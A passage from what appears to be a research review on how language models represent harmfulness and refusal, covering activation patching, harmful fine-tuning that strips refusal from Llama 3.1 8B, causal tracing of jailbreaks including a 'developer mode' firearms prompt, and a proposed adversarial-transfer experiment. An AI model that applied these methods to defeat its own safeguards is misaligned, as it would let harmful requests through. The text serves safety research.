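That is less impressive than it sounds. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found on their own prompts that a classifier based only on which words occurred scored 0.834 to 0.846, and that models without safety training scored 0.907 to 0.944. AUROC also doesn't depend on where the scores fall relative to a cut-off. After harmful fine-tuning, Lee and colleagues' probes still had AUROCs of 0.750 to 0.995, but with the original cut-off they classified at most 60% of prompts correctly in 49 of 72 measurements.

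Li and Harris next asked whether a readable harm signal is enough to produce a refusal. Of 200 harmful prompts, 62 scored as harmful at layer 20 but still received a harmful answer. The researchers then changed whether the model ran or skipped a single later layer while reading the prompt. In one case, skipping layer 21 made the model write a fake news report it had refused to write. In another, running layer 20, which the model would have skipped, turned a harmful answer into a refusal.

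Such reversals were rare. Counting only cases where two automatic judges agreed, six refusals became harmful answers, one harmful answer became a refusal, and 170 other refusals did not change. Each case is a pair of a prompt and a layer, so there may be fewer different prompts than cases. A later layer can occasionally decide the outcome after harm has become readable.

### A transfer that rests on one pair

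Li and Harris used a harmless request for a tutorial that teaches developers to find and repair authentication vulnerabilities, and a harmful request for one that teaches attackers to exploit them. At layer 16, they replaced only the state at the last token of the harmless prompt with the state from the harmful prompt. The model had previously started the tutorial straight away, but after the replacement it first said that it was "not capable of providing tutorials", then offered an outline of how developers could find and repair the vulnerabilities.

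So the tendency to refuse moved at least partly with the copied state, while the answer kept the harmless request's purpose. Copying the prompt's own state back into it changed nothing, and copying in a random state of the same size didn't produce the refusal.

But this is only one pair of prompts, and one success in one attempt is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a method that works only 5% of the time, even if nobody selected the example for its result. The two prompts also share a subject, so the example is a weak test of whether the topic moves. There was no harmless donor for comparison, and a state from another harmless prompt might also have disturbed the model enough to produce an odd opening, as happened when Kwon replaced whole states.

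Lee and colleagues ran a much larger experiment that includes that control, though it concerns a different kind of failure. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 100 harmful examples until it stopped refusing. They then copied the original model's state into the fine-tuned model at a single layer, while it processed the prompt and at every step of the answer. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests refused, as a range over three training runs.

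| Request that supplied the copied state | Layer 14 | Layer 18 | Layer 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same request | 15–75 | 90–95 | 93–95 |
| Another harmful request | 15–47 | 47–55 | 90–95 |
| A harmless request | 5–10 | 0–7 | 0 |

The harmless donors restored almost no refusal, so disruption doesn't explain the result. At layer 18, a state from a different harmful request restored about half of the refusals. The refusing state therefore seems to be partly general and partly dependent on a match with the request. Layer 27 is harder to interpret because it is close to the output and the copying continued at every step, so the model may just have repeated the refusal that the donor run was producing.

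Kwon took the difference between the small Alibaba model's state when it refused and its state after an agreeable opening, and averaged it over 260 harmful requests so that it wasn't specific to any one of them. Adding this average during the first half of the answer raised refusal from about zero to 74% on 100 new harmful requests with the agreeable opening, while adding a random vector of the same size had no effect. On harmless requests with the same opening, adding the average raised refusal only from 12% to 18%.

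An average over so many requests contains little information about any one topic, yet its effect depended heavily on the request it was added to. The model must therefore still have been using information from that request. This is a good example of a general state whose effect depends on the request, but the state represents refusal rather than harmfulness.

### How the request stays available

Replacing the state at the last token doesn't change the request's tokens, because they come earlier. The answer's tokens can still attend to them, as in a suffix attack, so the answer can take its topic from the request and its tendency to refuse from the new state. But the replacement may change how much attention the request receives, so the answer may not keep the topic.

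Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that a transferred state can direct what the model retrieves from the new prompt. In their example, the first prompt says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks about Tim. The second pairs the names differently, puts Ann second with pie, and asks about her. Copying the last token's state from the second prompt into the first can lead to three different answers. The answer is "jam" if the state pointed to the second position, "ale" if it pointed to whatever goes with Ann, and "pie" if it pointed to the pie itself. All three kinds of pointer occurred across nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

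In Gemma 2 2B, the last token held these pointers at layers 16 to 18. Copying the state from a later layer, after the model has fetched the answer, would transfer the donor prompt's content instead of a pointer. The choice of layer could therefore determine whether a harmful state seems to have a topic.

### What real binding would require

The hypothesis is sometimes put as a claim that the harmful state becomes "attached" to the request. Research on how models link facts in a prompt gives that word a stricter meaning. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied prompts saying, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. To answer a question about Bob, the model has to keep the pairs apart. They found that it marks the two members of each pair with matching tags, which they call binding IDs. For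 entity $e$ and attribute $a$ in pair $k$, the states are approximately

$$\Gamma_E(e,k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

where $f$ represents the content and $b$ the tag. Swapping only the countries' tags should make the model place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. On the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA, this swap reduced accuracy from 99% or more to at most 3%. Swapping the people's tags as well restored it to at least 97%, and random vectors had almost no effect.

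By this standard, showing that a model binds harmfulness to a request would require a prompt with at least two requests, such as one for a phishing email and one for a soup recipe. The model would have to tag one request as the target of the harmful state, and swapping the tags would have to move the harmfulness to the soup recipe without changing either topic. None of the transfer experiments tested this.

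When a prompt contains only one request, the model doesn't have to track which request the harmfulness belongs to. A general state and the request can both influence the answer without any tag linking them. Carried harmfulness therefore doesn't need binding in the strict sense, and a harmful answer on the right topic isn't evidence of such binding.

Correct behaviour can't establish such a mechanism either. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small models to complete patterns such as ABA and ABB. Models trained on two rules with a vocabulary of 100 tokens solved new problems, but swapping their internal marker for A or B changed the answer only 5% of the time, so they had found another way to solve the task. Training on ten rules raised this figure to 95%.

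### Tracing harmful answers through the model

Causal tracing copies states component by component to find which ones affect an output. Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, applied it to six small Qwen and Llama models, using pairs of requests such as a tutorial on making a bomb and one on making a book. They copied one component $M$ at a time from the harmless run into the harmful run and measured

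$$\mathrm{IE}(M) = \lVert P_{\text{harmful}} - P_{\text{harmless}} \rVert - \lVert P^{*}_{\text{harmful}}(M) - P_{\text{harmless}} \rVert$$

where each $P$ is the set of probabilities for the next token and the star marks the run with the copy. A positive value means that the copy moved the prediction toward that of the harmless run.

The effect was largest in the late layers, though it was negative in the last one. It came mostly from the small networks that process each token separately, and attention contributed little. Most of the effect also came from the last quarter of the prompt's tokens. Ganguli and Moraffah conclude that harmful generation arises late in the model.

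The measure doesn't support such a strong conclusion. Late layers and final tokens are closest to the next-token prediction, so changes there should affect it most. The requests had no attack added, so in the chat models the trace may reflect refusal. In the bomb and book example, copying layer 22 had one of the largest effects, 0.26, but it changed the most likely token from "calor" to "shelter". Neither token looks like the start of a refusal or of bomb-making instructions.

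Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, studied successful attacks. For each one, they copied features from the run where the model refused the plain request into the attacked run, one feature at one token at a time. On Llama 3.1 8B, about six changes were enough on average to restore the first word of the refusal, while two earlier methods generally failed even after 20. Most of the changes were at the request's tokens in early layers, but they had shifted toward template tokens and punctuation by the middle layers.

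One attack combined a claim that the model was in a "developer mode" with a question about how to acquire firearms illegally. The model refused again after two changes at layer 11, which strengthened a feature that is active on harmful requests and weakened one associated with harmless coding questions. In this one case, the attack seems to have suppressed the model's recognition that the request was harmful. But the features can be hard to interpret. At layer 3, the last change needed to restore refusal strengthened a feature for harmless questions.

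Tracing can identify a place where a change is enough to produce a behaviour, but the model may be able to produce that behaviour elsewhere too. Lee and colleagues froze layers 0 to 17 of Llama 3.1 8B during fine-tuning, including layer 15, where copying had restored refusal. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples still removed refusal, and copying then restored it at layer 27 or 28 instead.

### The missing experiment

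Every transfer between different requests described here moved a state from a model that was refusing or about to refuse. Carried harmfulness concerns the state created by an adversarial input, and moving a refusing state can't show what that adversarial state contains. Ben-Tov and colleagues moved states created by suffixes, but only between runs of the same request. Akar averaged the changes caused by many suffixes and transferred the result successfully, but the behavior transferred was answering in German.

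The same method would work for harmfulness. An experimenter would take a universal input and run it with many donor requests $x_i$, then run the same requests with a random input of the same kind and size. The average change at the template tokens is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[h(x_i, \text{adversarial}) - h(x_i, \text{random})\big]$$

Subtracting the second run removes much of the effect of the request itself and of adding any gibberish. Averaging over varied requests removes most of the remaining effect of their topics. The experimenter would then add $\Delta$ to prompts that are on other subjects and don't contain the adversarial input.

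It would be best to compute $\Delta$ twice, once with harmful donors and once with harmless ones. With harmful donors, $\Delta$ could include harmfulness that comes from the answer the model is about to give, which any successful attack would produce. Harmless donors avoid this problem, but the model has little tendency to refuse them, so $\Delta$ could miss the suppression of refusal. As a further control, the experimenter could remove the model's refusal direction so that it answers harmful donors without any adversarial input, and compute the resulting change.

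The table shows what each explanation predicts for three kinds of recipient.

| Explanation | Harmful request, normally refused | Soup recipe | Question the model declines because it lacks the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carried harmfulness | Harmful answer | Harmful content that nobody asked for | No firm prediction |
| Suppressed refusal | Harmful answer | Ordinary recipe | Perhaps an attempt, if both kinds of refusal share a signal |
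| Suppressed recognition | Harmful answer, unless the model recovers the harm from the request's tokens | Ordinary recipe | Still declines |
| Pushed compliance | Harmful answer | Ordinary recipe | An attempt, probably with invented details |

The harmful recipient prompt mainly checks that the transfer works. The soup recipe tests whether the transferred state carries harmfulness, and the unanswerable question helps distinguish the other three explanations. Under all four explanations, the answer should stay on the recipient's subject. If the donors' subjects appeared instead, the transferred state wouldn't be general.

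The number of harmless recipient prompts matters because a small sample could easily miss a weak effect. If none of $n$ prompts gets a harmful answer, the highest true rate compatible with that result at the 95% level solves $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, which gives roughly $p = 3/n$. Ruling out a rate above 1% would take about 300 harmless prompts, such as requests for recipes, with no harmful answers.

Qi and colleagues trained their image to produce ethnic insults, so advice on poisoning a guest would be better evidence of a general harmfulness than insults would be.
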